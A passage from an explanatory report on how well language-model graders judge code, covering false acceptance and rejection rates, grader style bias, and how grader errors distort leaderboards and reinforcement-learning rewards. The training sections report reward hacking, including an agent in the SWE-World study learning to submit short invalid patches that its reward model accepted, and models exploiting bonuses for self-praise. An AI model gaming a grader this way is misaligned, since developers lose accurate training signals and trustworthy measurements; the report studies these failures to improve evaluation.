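| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 58.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 71.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 82.0% |

Reasoning mattered more than size or special training. Qwen3-8B, a small general-purpose model, did much better than a judge with almost nine times as many parameters. But picking the better of two answers is easier in one respect than grading, because one of the two always works, so the percentages can't be converted into false acceptance rates.

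In a second experiment, which is closer to partial-credit grading, ten open reasoning models scored each answer separately from 1 to 5. In 37% to 60% of pairs, depending on the model, the failing answer received the same score as the working one. Qwen3-14B scored the working answer higher in 45.5% of pairs, tied the two in 46.9% and scored the failing answer higher in 7.6%. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gave the failing answer the higher score more often than it did the working one. Jiang and colleagues don't report which scores were tied, so it is unclear how often the failing code got too much credit and how often the working code got too little.

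Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the code. Twelve judges picked the working answer in 79% of pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet but 62% of those written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The benchmark included a problem only if the model writing the answers sometimes failed it, so a stronger model's pairs probably came from harder problems. As models get better at writing code, their remaining mistakes may be harder for graders to find.

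### Two studies from November 2026

Farrag had six models, including GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, review 424 correct and 612 buggy programs. In each review, a model decided whether a short program met a written requirement. When the models gave only a verdict, they accepted buggy programs 1.0% of the time. When they also gave an explanation and a fix, the rate was 0.8%, or about 30 acceptances in nearly 3,700 reviews of buggy programs.

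The models usually rejected the buggy programs for the right reason. Farrag had another model compare each explanation with the known defect, and it marked 99.5% of the explanations as identifying that defect. Verdicts were also fairly stable, changing in 2.6% of the 3,341 requests that were accidentally sent twice.

An acceptance is less reliable when more of the submitted code is wrong. With the 1.0% false acceptance rate and Farrag's lowest estimate of false rejections, 3.7%, a grader given 100 submissions, 10 of them buggy, would accept about 87 correct programs and 0.1 buggy ones. If 90 were buggy, which is possible when a weak model attempts hard problems, it would accept about 9.6 correct programs and 0.9 buggy ones. About one in 12 accepted programs would then be wrong, even though the grader's error rates are the same.

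Mahmud tested 12 models as graders of Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. The benchmark has 114 specifications, each with a correct module and a buggy one, both confirmed by simulation. In 97 of the pairs, the buggy module was a real failed attempt by a code-writing model. Each model graded one module at a time. The table shows seven of the 12 models.

| Model | False acceptance | False rejection |
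|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 11.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% |

Small differences in the middle column mean little, since 3.5% of 114 modules is four modules. The models differ far more in how much correct code they reject. GPT-4.1 accepted fewer buggy modules than Claude Haiku 5.5, but it also rejected more than half of the correct ones, and a grader that rejects most code will catch most bugs even if it can't tell buggy code from correct code.

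Mahmud compared the models' explanations with the real defects. Across all 12 models, 94% of correct rejections named the real defect. Llama 3.3 70B was much less reliable, rejecting 74% of the buggy modules but giving the right reason for only 41%.

The wrong code in both studies consisted mostly of complete attempts at the right task, so we can infer little from the rates about stubs or irrelevant code, which should be easier to reject, though earlier graders sometimes gave them points. Neither study included code that doesn't compile, so the rates don't apply to it.

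### How often do graders reject correct code?

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) found the strongest evidence that graders too often reject correct code. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, correct and buggy versions of more than 700 Python programs. The models rejected an average of 41.9% of the correct programs when the prompt asked only for a verdict, and 60.7% when it also asked for an explanation and a fix.

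GPT-4o changed the most. On the HumanEval tasks, its false rejection rate rose from 26.2% to 73.2%. On MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, asking for an explanation and a fix cut its false acceptances from 19 to nearly zero but raised its false rejections from 184 to 451.

Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 of the models' explanations for rejecting correct code. In 48%, the stated reason was a logic error, often without an input that would reveal it. Another 14% included a requirement that wasn't in the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

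GPT-4o's rate of rejecting correct code varies between experiments. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, found that GPT-4o rejected 47.6% of correct HumanEval programs when asked for a verdict, compared with 26.2% in the later study. The rate fell to 14.6% when the prompt had the model summarize what the task required, summarize what the code did, and then compare the two. But that experiment used only correct programs, so a prompt that simply made the model more lenient would have looked just as good.

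Farrag repeated the later study with newer models and found that many of its labels were wrong. The published program for checking MBPP answers defined the tests but never ran them. When Farrag ran them, 26 of the 533 entries labeled correct failed. The 533 entries came from only 91 tasks, so one faulty program could count against a grader several times.

The table shows how the error rates changed with newer models and better labels. The "audited" row adds Java programs and leaves out programs that didn't compile or whose labels the tests didn't support. The "corrected" row accounts for further defects that Farrag found in the disputed programs. In each cell, the first figure is for a verdict alone and the second is for a verdict with an explanation and a fix.

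| Models and labels | False rejection | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original labels | 41.9% → 60.7% | 11.5% → 7.9% |
| Farrag's six models, original labels | 14.9% → 20.3% | 6.8% → 5.6% |
| Farrag's six models, audited labels | 10.6% → 16.0% | 1.0% → 0.8% |
| Farrag's six models, corrected labels | 3.7% → 5.9% | 1.0% → 0.8% |

On the original labels, the newer models rejected about a third as much of the code labeled correct as the older ones did. The models, their settings and the way Farrag accessed them all changed between the two studies, so the drop may not be due to better models alone. Correcting the labels reduced the rate much further, because many "false" rejections were justified. In one round of checks, Farrag confirmed 39 more defective programs among those labeled correct, and in 29 cases a model that rejected the program had already identified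 the defect. The corrected rates may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that a model had rejected, and some of the accepted ones may also be faulty.

The models may sometimes accept code that doesn't compile. In the false acceptance column, the rate was 6.8% instead of 1.0% with the original labels, which cover all the non-compiling programs. We can't treat the difference as undeserved credit, because some of those programs were correct apart from their indentation, and the prompt told the models to ignore indentation errors. Farrag doesn't report a separate rate for the non-compiling programs.

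The newest models still reject correct programs, at widely varying rates. On the audited labels, with a verdict-only prompt, GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 1.9% of correct programs and GPT-6 Luna rejected 24.8%. Stronger models in the same family tend to reject fewer. When asked to explain and fix, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8%, compared with 18.6% for Claude Haiku 5.5. But a coding agent based on GPT-6.2 Astra rejected 26 of 143 correct HumanEval programs (18.2%), while accepting none of the 157 buggy ones. Some of the 26 may have had real defects, since this test did not use the corrected labels.

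### Giving the verdict before the reason

In their longest prompt, Jin and Chen asked for the verdict before the explanation. Mahmud found that this order matters. The standard prompt in the Verilog study also put the verdict first, and in 15 responses the model then reached the opposite conclusion in its explanation. For example, Gemma 4 31B declared a module correct, then explained that it computed XOR when the specification required XNOR.

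Mahmud then took three models that had rejected a lot of correct code and tested the effects of the order and the reasoning instruction separately. Putting the reason before the verdict raised their accuracy by an average of 8 percentage points. Telling them to trace the logic step by step, while still giving the verdict first, lowered it by about a point. Having them trace the logic before the verdict worked best and raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70% to 86%, mostly by reducing false rejections. The harm that Jin and Chen attributed to explanations may therefore depend partly on whether the explanation comes before or after the verdict. Taking a majority vote over five answers from the same model didn't help, because the model usually made the same mistake every time.

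### Low marks in a classroom

Graders that give points can also be too strict. Qiu, Azimi and Lensky (2026), in *Mark My Works Autograder for Programming Courses*, tried one in a first-year engineering course at UNSW Canberra in Australia. Their system divides a rubric into small items, 24 for one assignment, and uses a language model to assess each one. The system gave 79 submissions an average of 59.95 out of 100, while human tutors had given 184 submissions an average of 80.53.

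The two averages cover different numbers of students, but that doesn't explain the gap. The regression line that Qiu and colleagues fitted to the 79 shared submissions implies that the tutors gave those an average score of about 79. The grader's scores had a correlation of −0.177 with the tutors' scores, which is not statistically different from zero, so the grader was not simply applying the tutors' standards more strictly.

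Some of the low marks may reflect technical failures. In one published pair of comments, the tutor praises the student's reuse of code, while the grader reports that the code is missing. Another 41 submissions didn't get through the system, so they received provisional scores of zero and went to a person for review. The averages exclude them. The pilot is therefore weak evidence that language models mark harshly in general, although it fits the earlier result that grading a Java exam one rubric step at a time produced much lower marks than human graders gave.

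### Planted bugs are easier to catch than real ones

Many studies create wrong programs by mutation, which means automatically making one small change to a correct program, such as replacing `<` with `<=`. Graders tend to do well on these programs. GPT-4-turbo caught most of the bugs that Crupi and colleagues planted, though it did poorly on wrong functions that models had written from scratch.

The two results are hard to compare because they come from different sets of functions. The researchers mutated only functions that both models had already judged correctly, which may have been the easier ones. Mahmud made a fairer comparison by using 42 circuit designs that each had a correct module, a mutated one and a real failed attempt by a model. The 12 graders gave 504 verdicts on each kind of bug, accepting the real failures 28 times (5.6%) and the mutants nine times (1.8%). Ten of the 12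 accepted real failures more often than mutants. They rejected the correct modules at nearly the same rate in both conditions, so they hadn't just become stricter overall.

Mahmud suggests that a planted bug stands out from the code around it, the same explanation suggested earlier for GPT-4-turbo's results. If so, Farrag's 1.0% is probably too low for code that models write, because the bugs in that study were planted. The Verilog results suggest that the true rate for recent models is still only a few percent, at least on short, well-specified tasks.

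False acceptances can also come from errors in the benchmark. Mahmud found six modules labeled buggy that behaved exactly like the correct ones and failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Before they were removed, these six accounted for half of the bugs that the graders appeared to miss.

### Do models notice that code will not compile?

A few studies have tested this directly, using models from 2024. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2024) built CodeJudge-Eval, a benchmark unrelated to the CodeJudge grader, from 1,860 Python programs that 16 models had written for contest problems. Of these, 178 were correct, 172 had a syntax error such as an unmatched parenthesis or bad indentation, and 1,510 failed for other reasons. In the easiest version of the test, the grader chose among those three outcomes, so the prompt listed syntax errors as a possibility.

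Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose correctly for 80.1% of the programs, but always answering "fails in some other way" would have been right for 81.2%. The researchers therefore also calculated an F1 score for each outcome, which is high only if the grader finds most of the programs with that outcome and is usually right when it names that outcome. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average F1 over the three outcomes was 0.51, out of a maximum of 1.

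The paper doesn't report a score for syntax errors alone, but its other figures limit what that score could be. Claude's overall accuracy was 80.1%, so its F1 on the largest group must have been at least 0.86. Its scores for the other two groups can then have averaged no more than about 0.33. So it did badly at recognizing correct programs, programs with syntax errors, or both.

Such tests can also leave out the most extreme cases. This benchmark originally included 134 more programs labeled as syntax errors, but the researchers removed them after finding that they were all empty. The results therefore don't show whether a grader would give credit to a blank submission.

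Albuquerque, Gheyi and Ribeiro (2024), in *Evaluating the Capability of LLMs in Identifying Compilation Errors in Configurable Systems*, asked three chatbots whether each of 50 short programs in C++, Java and C compiled. None of the programs did. ChatGPT4 detected the problem in 41, Le Chat Mistral in 28 and Gemini Advanced 1.5 in 27.

Detection depended heavily on the type of error. ChatGPT4 found all eight missing semicolons and Le Chat Mistral found seven. For mismatched brackets, ChatGPT4 found all six and the other two found none. Even ChatGPT4 had more trouble with errors that require some understanding of the program. It noticed seven of ten cases where the code used a variable outside the block that defined it.

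Because every program had an error, a chatbot that always answered "no" would have scored 50 out of 50, so the results can't show how often the chatbots would have rejected code that compiles. A second experiment used 30 short C programs whose optional sections could be combined into 103 versions. Forty of those versions didn't compile, and ChatGPT4 identified 38 of them. Albuquerque and colleagues don't report how often it wrongly flagged the other 63.

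ChatGPT4 also repaired 44 of the 50 programs, three more than it had recognized as broken. One had a `for` loop with no closing parenthesis. ChatGPT4 didn't report the error, but it suggested a simpler kind of loop, and the rewritten line happened to compile.

A direct question about compiling is also easier than most grading tasks, where the model has to judge whether the code solves a problem and isn't told to check the syntax. Even much newer models can miss faults that the question doesn't mention. GPT-5.2, for example, missed most of the crashes in Spiess and colleagues' output-prediction test.

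## What do these errors do to model rankings and to training?

When a benchmark compares models by their average grader score, credit for failed code counts toward each model's total. Suppose passing code always scores 1 and a model's failed code scores c on average. If the model passes a share p of the tasks, its overall score is

p + (1 − p)c.

The table applies this formula to two invented models.

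| Model | Pass rate | Average score for failed code | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 0.74 | 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.74 = 0.826 |
| B | 16% | 0.86 | 0.16 + 0.84 × 0.86 = 0.882 |

Model B solves about half as many tasks as model A but still ranks higher. Model A loses 0.26 points on each failure, while model B loses only 0.14. Because most of both models' answers fail, this difference outweighs model A's extra successes.

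If the grader gives both models' failures the same credit, it ranks the models correctly but shrinks the gap between them. With c at 0.8, A scores 0.866 and B scores 0.832, so a 17-point difference in pass rate becomes a 3.4-point difference in score. Both scores are also far higher than the models' pass rates.

A rank correlation would not reveal either problem, because it depends only on the order of the answers, and raising every failure from 0 to 0.8 leaves that order unchanged. In the table's example, the grader ranks the two models in the wrong order even though it scores every passing answer above every failed one, provided that no single failure scores a full 1.

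### A vendor's audit of failed patches

Faros AI's *The effort halo* provides evidence that graders give some models' failures more credit than others'. Faros AI, a software company that compares coding models on its customers' past work, audited its own grader. For each task, one model explores the code repository and writes a weighted checklist of what a correct solution needs. A second model then scores each patch (a set of edits to the code) from 0 to 1 against that checklist. It doesn't run the patch or see which model wrote it.

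The audit used 217 tasks that seven models had all attempted, taken from SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark. The table shows the average score for patches that failed the tests.

| Model | Developer | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 0.85 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.81 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | Google | 0.87 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | Google | 0.80 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite 3.1 | Google | 0.68 |
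| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 mini | OpenAI | 0.74 |

If two models each passed 30% of the tasks and their failures scored 0.87 and 0.68, their overall scores would differ by 0.7 × 0.19, or about 0.13.

Some of the range is justified, because stronger models' failures tend to be closer to working. To remove most of that effect, Faros AI looked only at patches that passed none of their tests, and large differences remained. The model with the highest average score on these patches, 0.86, had solved 16% of all the tasks. Another model had solved 33% but scored lower on its failed patches, although they looked closer to valid solutions when the company reviewed them by hand.

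A patch can also fail every test because of one mechanical fault, such as a broken import, and still deserve a high usefulness score. The company checked for this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of smaller bug-fixing tasks for which it had full test logs. Such faults caused only about 1% of the high-scoring failures. The other patches looked plausible but didn't work for other reasons.

The score also depended on the agent software, the program through which a model searches and edits a repository. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failed patches averaged 0.68 with Agentless and 0.47 with SWE-agent. GPT-4o's averaged 0.61 and 0.40. Faros AI attributes both 0.21-point gaps to coding style, because the language model is the same in each comparison. But agent software can also change which tasks a model fails and how close its failed patches come to working, so part of each gap may reflect real differences in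 quality.

### Testing the effect of comments and logging

Models whose failures scored higher than expected also tended to write more comments, logging and error handling. To find out whether these features caused the high scores, Faros AI added or removed them without changing the faulty logic:

| Change to failed patches | Effect on score |
|---|---|
| Neutral comments added | −0.009 |
| Comments claiming the patch was correct added | +0.003 |
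| Original comments removed | −0.006 |
| Logging, error handling and comments added (Python) | −0.05 |
| Same (TypeScript and JavaScript) | −0.07 |
| Same (Go) | −0.03 |

Adding only comments had no statistically significant effect on scores. The larger additions lowered scores, mostly on checklist items about keeping the patch within its intended scope.

These results conflict with those of Moon and colleagues, who found that a comment calling the code correct made graders accept more wrong programs. Their graders gave one overall verdict on a short contest program, whereas the Faros grader works through a checklist for a repository patch. The models also differed, and any of these differences could explain the conflict.

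Faros AI ruled out comments and logging as explanations and concludes that the grader responds to a model's overall style, such as how it organizes a solution and divides up the logic. The company calls this an inference because no experiment changed a patch's whole style while keeping its behavior fixed, so the cause of the differences in credit is less certain than the differences themselves.

The graders still ranked models correctly when the differences between them were large. In the company's earlier validation, a model's average score on failed patches had a rank correlation of 0.94 with its true ability. Close comparisons were less reliable, so the company now treats score differences below about 0.07 as ties unless test results support a ranking. A difference of 0.07 corresponds to about ten percentage points of real success rate, which is enough to separate many neighboring models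 on a leaderboard.

The problem should shrink as models improve, because the formula multiplies c by the failure rate. Faros AI also compared four current systems that solved 58% to 68% of their tasks. Their average scores on patches that passed no tests differed by 0.10. If that difference applied to all failures of two systems that each solve 60%, their overall scores would differ by only 0.04. But the real gaps between leading systems are also small. Of these four, a system that solved 60% scored highest on complete failures, and one that solved 66% scored lowest.

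### Critics that read the tests but do not run them

The Faros grader scores patches without test results. Yadavally, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Critics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Code Changes*, tested whether a language model could predict those results by reading the tests. They showed Claude 3 Opus a patch and one of the task's hidden tests, and asked it whether the patch would pass that test. They predicted that a patch would succeed only if the model expected it to pass every test. The patches came from a coding agent's attempts at SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks from real Python projects.

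The critic's F1 score on individual tests was 91.6%. About 85% of the tests passed, so a critic that always predicted a pass would have scored about 92%. The actual critic recognized only about 10% of the failing tests.

For whole patches, its accuracy was 71.4% and its F1 was 82.1%. These figures and the published precision and recall imply that about 69% of the patches counted as successes in this comparison, so always predicting success would have given an accuracy of about 69% and an F1 of almost 82%.

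When the critic saw only the problem description and the patch, its predictions of success were right 32% of the time. Accepting every patch would have been right about as often, since 31% of the patches worked. The published figures imply that the critic accepted about 91% of the failed patches.

A lenient critic could still help to compare agents. Yadavally and colleagues used the test-reading critic on four agents that had solved 43%, 36%, 31% and 18% of the tasks. On about two-thirds of the tasks, ranking the agents by their predicted share of passed tests gave exactly the true order. Even a very lenient critic can rank agents correctly if it is about equally lenient toward all of them, but its scores would be a poor estimate of how often any one agent succeeds.

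Graders can also help choose among several patches for the same task. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), a model explored the repository and wrote a checklist, much as in the Faros system. Failed patches often scored around 0.4 to 0.5 and successful ones 0.85 to 1.0. When the grader picked one of 16 patches by Qwen3-32B for each task, its picks solved 40.6% of the tasks, compared with 22.6% for random picks and 51.4% for perfect ones.

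When a grader chooses among several patches from the same model, partial credit does little harm as long as a working patch scores highest. A style that the model uses in all its patches also affects this choice less than a leaderboard ranking, because it raises or lowers all the candidates' scores together. Faros AI found no effect of style above chance when its own grader chose among candidates.

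### How repeated attempts can hide broken code

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, so a lenient grader becomes more likely to count an unsolved problem as solved as k grows. If a grader has a 10% chance of accepting each wrong answer, independently of the others, it has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.9³²) of accepting at least one of 32 wrong answers.

The clearest example involves code that doesn't parse. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, Fetanat (2026) repeated an earlier evaluation of the small model Qwen2.5-7B and two versions of it that had been trained further, one with rewards from tests and the other with rewards from a language-model grader. Each model wrote 128 answers to each of 421 Python problems. Qwen2.5-72B then graded the answers with a reference solution in its prompt.

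| Model | Answers that parse | At least one accepted by the grader | At least one accepted that also parses | At least one passes the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.6% | 97.2% | 97.2% | 44.2% |
| Trained on test results | 37.0% | 95.3% | 66.3% | 30.2% |
| Trained on grader scores | 33.1% | 96.4% | 66.5% | 28.3% |

The grader rates the three models almost equally, although most answers from two of them can't run. Almost all the syntax errors in the last model's answers were unmatched closing brackets, as in `for i in range(1, len(numbers))):`. The grader accepted 60.56% of that model's malformed answers, compared with 83.35% of its answers that parsed. More than half of the answers it accepted from that model were malformed.

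In the original run, less than 1% of the answers from both trained versions were malformed, so the malformed code isn't evidence that training on either reward damaged the model. Fetanat couldn't find out what changed because records of the model files and settings were missing.

The test results in the table also understate all three models' ability, because some prompts didn't give the function name that the tests expected. That doesn't affect the finding about malformed code, none of which passed. In a controlled check, Fetanat added an extra bracket to between 10% and 60% of the original model's answers. The grader's score over 32 attempts changed by at most 0.24 percentage points.

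### How undeserved credit becomes a training signal

Developers also use scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each problem, a grader or a set of tests scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method, the push on each answer depends on how its score compares with the scores of the model's other answers to the same problem:

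push = (score − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's scores).

The table shows what this gives for groups of four answers.

| Group | Scores | Push on each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three wrong and one right, no credit for failures | 0, 0, 0, 1 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| Three wrong and one right, equal credit for failures | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 1 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| All wrong, credit for one | 0, 0, 0, 0.5 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
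| All wrong, no credit | 0, 0, 0, 0 | none |

Partial credit for wrong answers affects training only when some get more than others. When all four answers are wrong and one receives 0.5 while the rest receive 0, training pushes the model toward that answer as strongly as it would toward a correct one. If a grader gave 2 out of 4 to a stub and 0 to three failed attempts, the model would learn to write stubs.

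Over many training steps, a model can learn to produce more of whatever the grader overvalues. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, showed this outside programming. They trained a small model on instruction-following and health questions, and added a bonus to the grader's score for an irrelevant feature such as self-praise. In six of eight experiments, the total score kept rising while the score without the bonus fell or leveled off. On the health benchmark, training with the self-praise bonus lowered the model's result from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a bonus raised it to 47.4.

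The more often a feature accompanied good answers early in training, the sooner the model exploited it. A coding style that strong and weak patches share could be easy to exploit for the same reason, though this experiment didn't involve code.

### Training coding models on a grader's verdicts

This kind of failure occurred in *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026), which trained agents to fix bugs without running the tests. A reward model, trained on records of real test runs, read the patch and the tests and predicted whether the patch would pass. After about 20 training steps with a version of the reward model that gave its prediction immediately, the agent's sessions became much shorter, and the agent learned to submit short, invalid solutions that the reward model marked as correct.

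Another version of the reward model wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict, which raised its accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2%. Training with that version stayed stable and raised the agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, measured with real tests, from 52.0% to 55.0%. The reward model was still wrong on more than a quarter of patches, so a grader doesn't have to be nearly perfect to be useful in training. However, this reward model was given the tests and a correct patch, and many graders have neither.

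*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) showed that a reward model that is good at choosing the best patch can still fail when used for training. It compared two reward models that improved an agent's results by nearly the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points, when choosing among its attempts. Training went smoothly with one but became unstable and collapsed with the other.

The second reward model often gave high scores to failures and low scores to successes. It was also poorly calibrated, meaning its scores didn't match the real chance of success. In a well-calibrated model, patches that score 0.9 work about 90% of the time. Picking a winner only requires a good patch to score highest, but training uses the score of every attempt.

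The researchers then trained agents with four kinds of reward. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent solved on four benchmarks.

| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Good reward model only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests and good reward model | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
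| Poorly calibrated reward model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The good reward model did about as well as tests alone, and combining the two worked best, reaching 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified compared with 51.8% for tests alone. The combined reward adds the model's score, between 0 and 1, to a base of 1 for a patch that passes and 0 for a finished patch that fails. Undeserved credit can therefore reorder failures, but it can't make a failure score higher than a success.

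This reward model had learned from thousands of agent runs labeled with test results. A language model that only follows a prompt may be a worse source of rewards. In an experiment from *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), half of the reward came from running the code. The other half depended on Qwen2.5-7B's grade for the written reasoning and on how much that reasoning improved the result. The grader gave full marks to 573 of 600 logged samples, so it could hardly distinguish good reasoning from bad.

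After training with this grader, the model solved 67.07% of HumanEval problems, compared with 68.90% before training and 72.56% after training with a reward model made for the purpose. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the drop was three problems. On a version with stricter tests, training with the grader raised the model's score from 60.37% to 62.20%. The main harm from the grader's near-uniform credit was thus that the model improved less than it could have.

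Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a model on its own verdicts about its answers to school mathematics problems. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. On programming problems, a similar gap between acceptance and accuracy appeared without training when a grader chose the best of several answers. Before selection, a small model that graded its own programs already accepted about 45% of the wrong ones.

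### Partial credit from tests and syntax checks

Partial credit can mislead training even when it comes from running the code. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a reward equal to the share of tests passed with one that gives 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. In theory, the partial reward should help on hard problems, where all of a model's answers may fail at least one test, so the all-or-nothing reward provides no signal.

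The table shows how often the trained models solved a problem in one attempt and in at least one of 16 attempts.

| Model and training method | One attempt, all-or-nothing | One attempt, partial credit | 16 attempts, all-or-nothing | 16 attempts, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
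| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

Partial credit sped up early learning in the first of the four experiments but didn't produce a better model in any of them. To see why, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 sort failed programs into those that a small repair could fix and those with an unsuitable approach. Both kinds occurred in 318 tasks. In 116 of those, the best-scoring program with an unsuitable approach passed more tests than the best-scoring repairable one.

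In one example, a program that multiplied every number in a grid and then divided passed 84% of the tests, but it ran out of time when the numbers became too large. A more promising program passed fewer tests because of a logical error. The share of tests passed is objective, but it doesn't always measure how close a program is to being correct. A language model assigned these labels, so the exact counts are less certain than the training results.

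Rewarding code just for parsing can be worse. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained four models with a reward only for valid syntax. DiffuCoder, which drafts a whole program and then refines it, fell from solving 65.2% of HumanEval problems to 49.4%, and its scores on the other four benchmarks also fell. The scores of the two models that write from left to right changed little.

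A stub would earn the full syntax reward, but the researchers don't report whether DiffuCoder began writing stubs. They suggest the model exploited a target that was too easy to meet. A reward from static checking, which looks for faults without running the code, worked better, improving HumanEval results for three of the four models, including DiffuCoder.

Combining rubrics with tests has produced mixed results. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a rubric reward for the whole answer did not beat a test-only reward on two of four programming benchmarks. Applying the rubric to each reasoning step beat applying it to the whole answer on all four, by 0.18 to 1.47 percentage points.

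The best argument for rubrics is that tests can't measure useful work in a failed attempt. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, give the example of an agent that writes a script to reproduce a bug, then makes a small mistake in the final patch. With an all-or-nothing reward, this agent gets the same zero as one that made no useful progress.

One solution uses a rubric to choose among possible next steps while the agent works, but keeps the finished attempt as training data only if its patch passes the tests. This reportedly works better than selecting attempts by tests alone. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly recommends rewarding qualities such as good reasoning only when the code works, where tests make that possible.

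## Which checks catch what a language-model grader misses?

A parser would have rejected every malformed answer that Fetanat's grader accepted, using almost no computation. An execution gate is a rule that code must parse, compile or run before a grader may award certain marks. No single gate catches every fault, so a grading pipeline can apply several checks, starting with the one that needs the least computation: parse the code, compile or import it, run it on an example, run the full tests, and then have the model grade it.

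### Where each wrong answer fails

The table shows what each check catches when the task is to flatten `lst`, a list of lists. It includes the three wrong answers from before, two new ones and a correct one. The example input is `[[1, 2], [3]]`, and the full tests add `[]` and `[[1], [2], [3]]`.

| Answer | First check it fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `[x for x in lst` | Parsing | The closing bracket is missing |
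| `[x for sub in lst for x in subs]` | Running the example | `subs` is undefined, so Python raises an error |
| `[x for x in lst]` | Comparing the example's result | It returns the nested list unchanged |
| `def flatten(lst): pass` | Comparing the example's result | It returns `None` |
| `lst[0] + lst[1]` | Full tests | It ignores the third inner list and crashes on `[]` |
| `[x for sub in lst for x in sub]` | None | It is correct |

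A check that only requires code to run without an error catches the missing bracket and the undefined name, but misses the stub and the line that copies the list. Those two are caught only if the pipeline compares the output with the right answer or a careful reader notices that neither one flattens anything.

Importing a Python file doesn't reveal an undefined name inside a function, because Python looks up the name only when that line runs. A C++ or Rust compiler would reject an undefined name, and a linter, which looks for faults without running the code, would flag it.

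The choice of test input matters too. If the only test were the empty list, the line that copies the list would pass. The line with the undefined name would also pass, because its inner loop would never start.

The model comes last because it can judge qualities the tests don't measure. For example, `sum(lst, [])` gives the right result on all three inputs, but it copies the growing list at every step, so it becomes slow when there are many inner lists.

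### How much each check adds

*Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a learned scorer picks correct code after such checks have filtered the answers. The scorer is a small language model trained, rather than prompted, to predict whether code is correct. Like a prompted grader, it reads code without running it. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B wrote 128 answers per problem. The table shows how often the top-ranked answer out of 64 was correct after each check had removed the answers that failed it.

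| Check before scoring | CodeContests | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3% | 81.4% |
| Syntax | 6.6% | 82.4% |
| Linter | 6.6% | 82.2% |
| One test | 16.9% | 86.0% |
| Ten tests | 18.1% | 90.1% |
| All tests, no scorer | 20.7% | 96.0% |

On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, a single test more than doubled the success rate, while the syntax check hardly changed it. Only 1.3% of the answers had syntax errors, and the scorer had already ranked most of those near the bottom. The answers that failed tests ranked about 31 places higher on average. Many contained small mistakes that barely change how the code looks, such as using `/`, which doesn't round down, instead of `//`.

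Syntax checks matter much more when malformed code is common, as it was in Fetanat's experiment.

Running a few tests first also saves money. Orlanski and colleagues estimate that running all the CodeContests tests costs $28 per 100,000 programs, while running a few tests and then the scorer costs at most $2.40.

### Blocking broken code or just telling the model about it

A pipeline can reject code that doesn't compile, or it can show the compiler's error to the model and use the model's verdict. Sollenberger, Patel and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches in *LLM4VV*, using small programs that test compilers for OpenACC, a system for marking C and C++ code to run in parallel. They damaged about half of the files and used DeepSeek-Coder 33B, an older open model, to classify each file as valid or invalid.

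The table shows the share of files rejected. The reading-only results come from an earlier set of files, so comparisons with that column are approximate.

| Change to the file | Reading only | Compiler and run results in the prompt | Must compile and run first |
|---|---|---|---|
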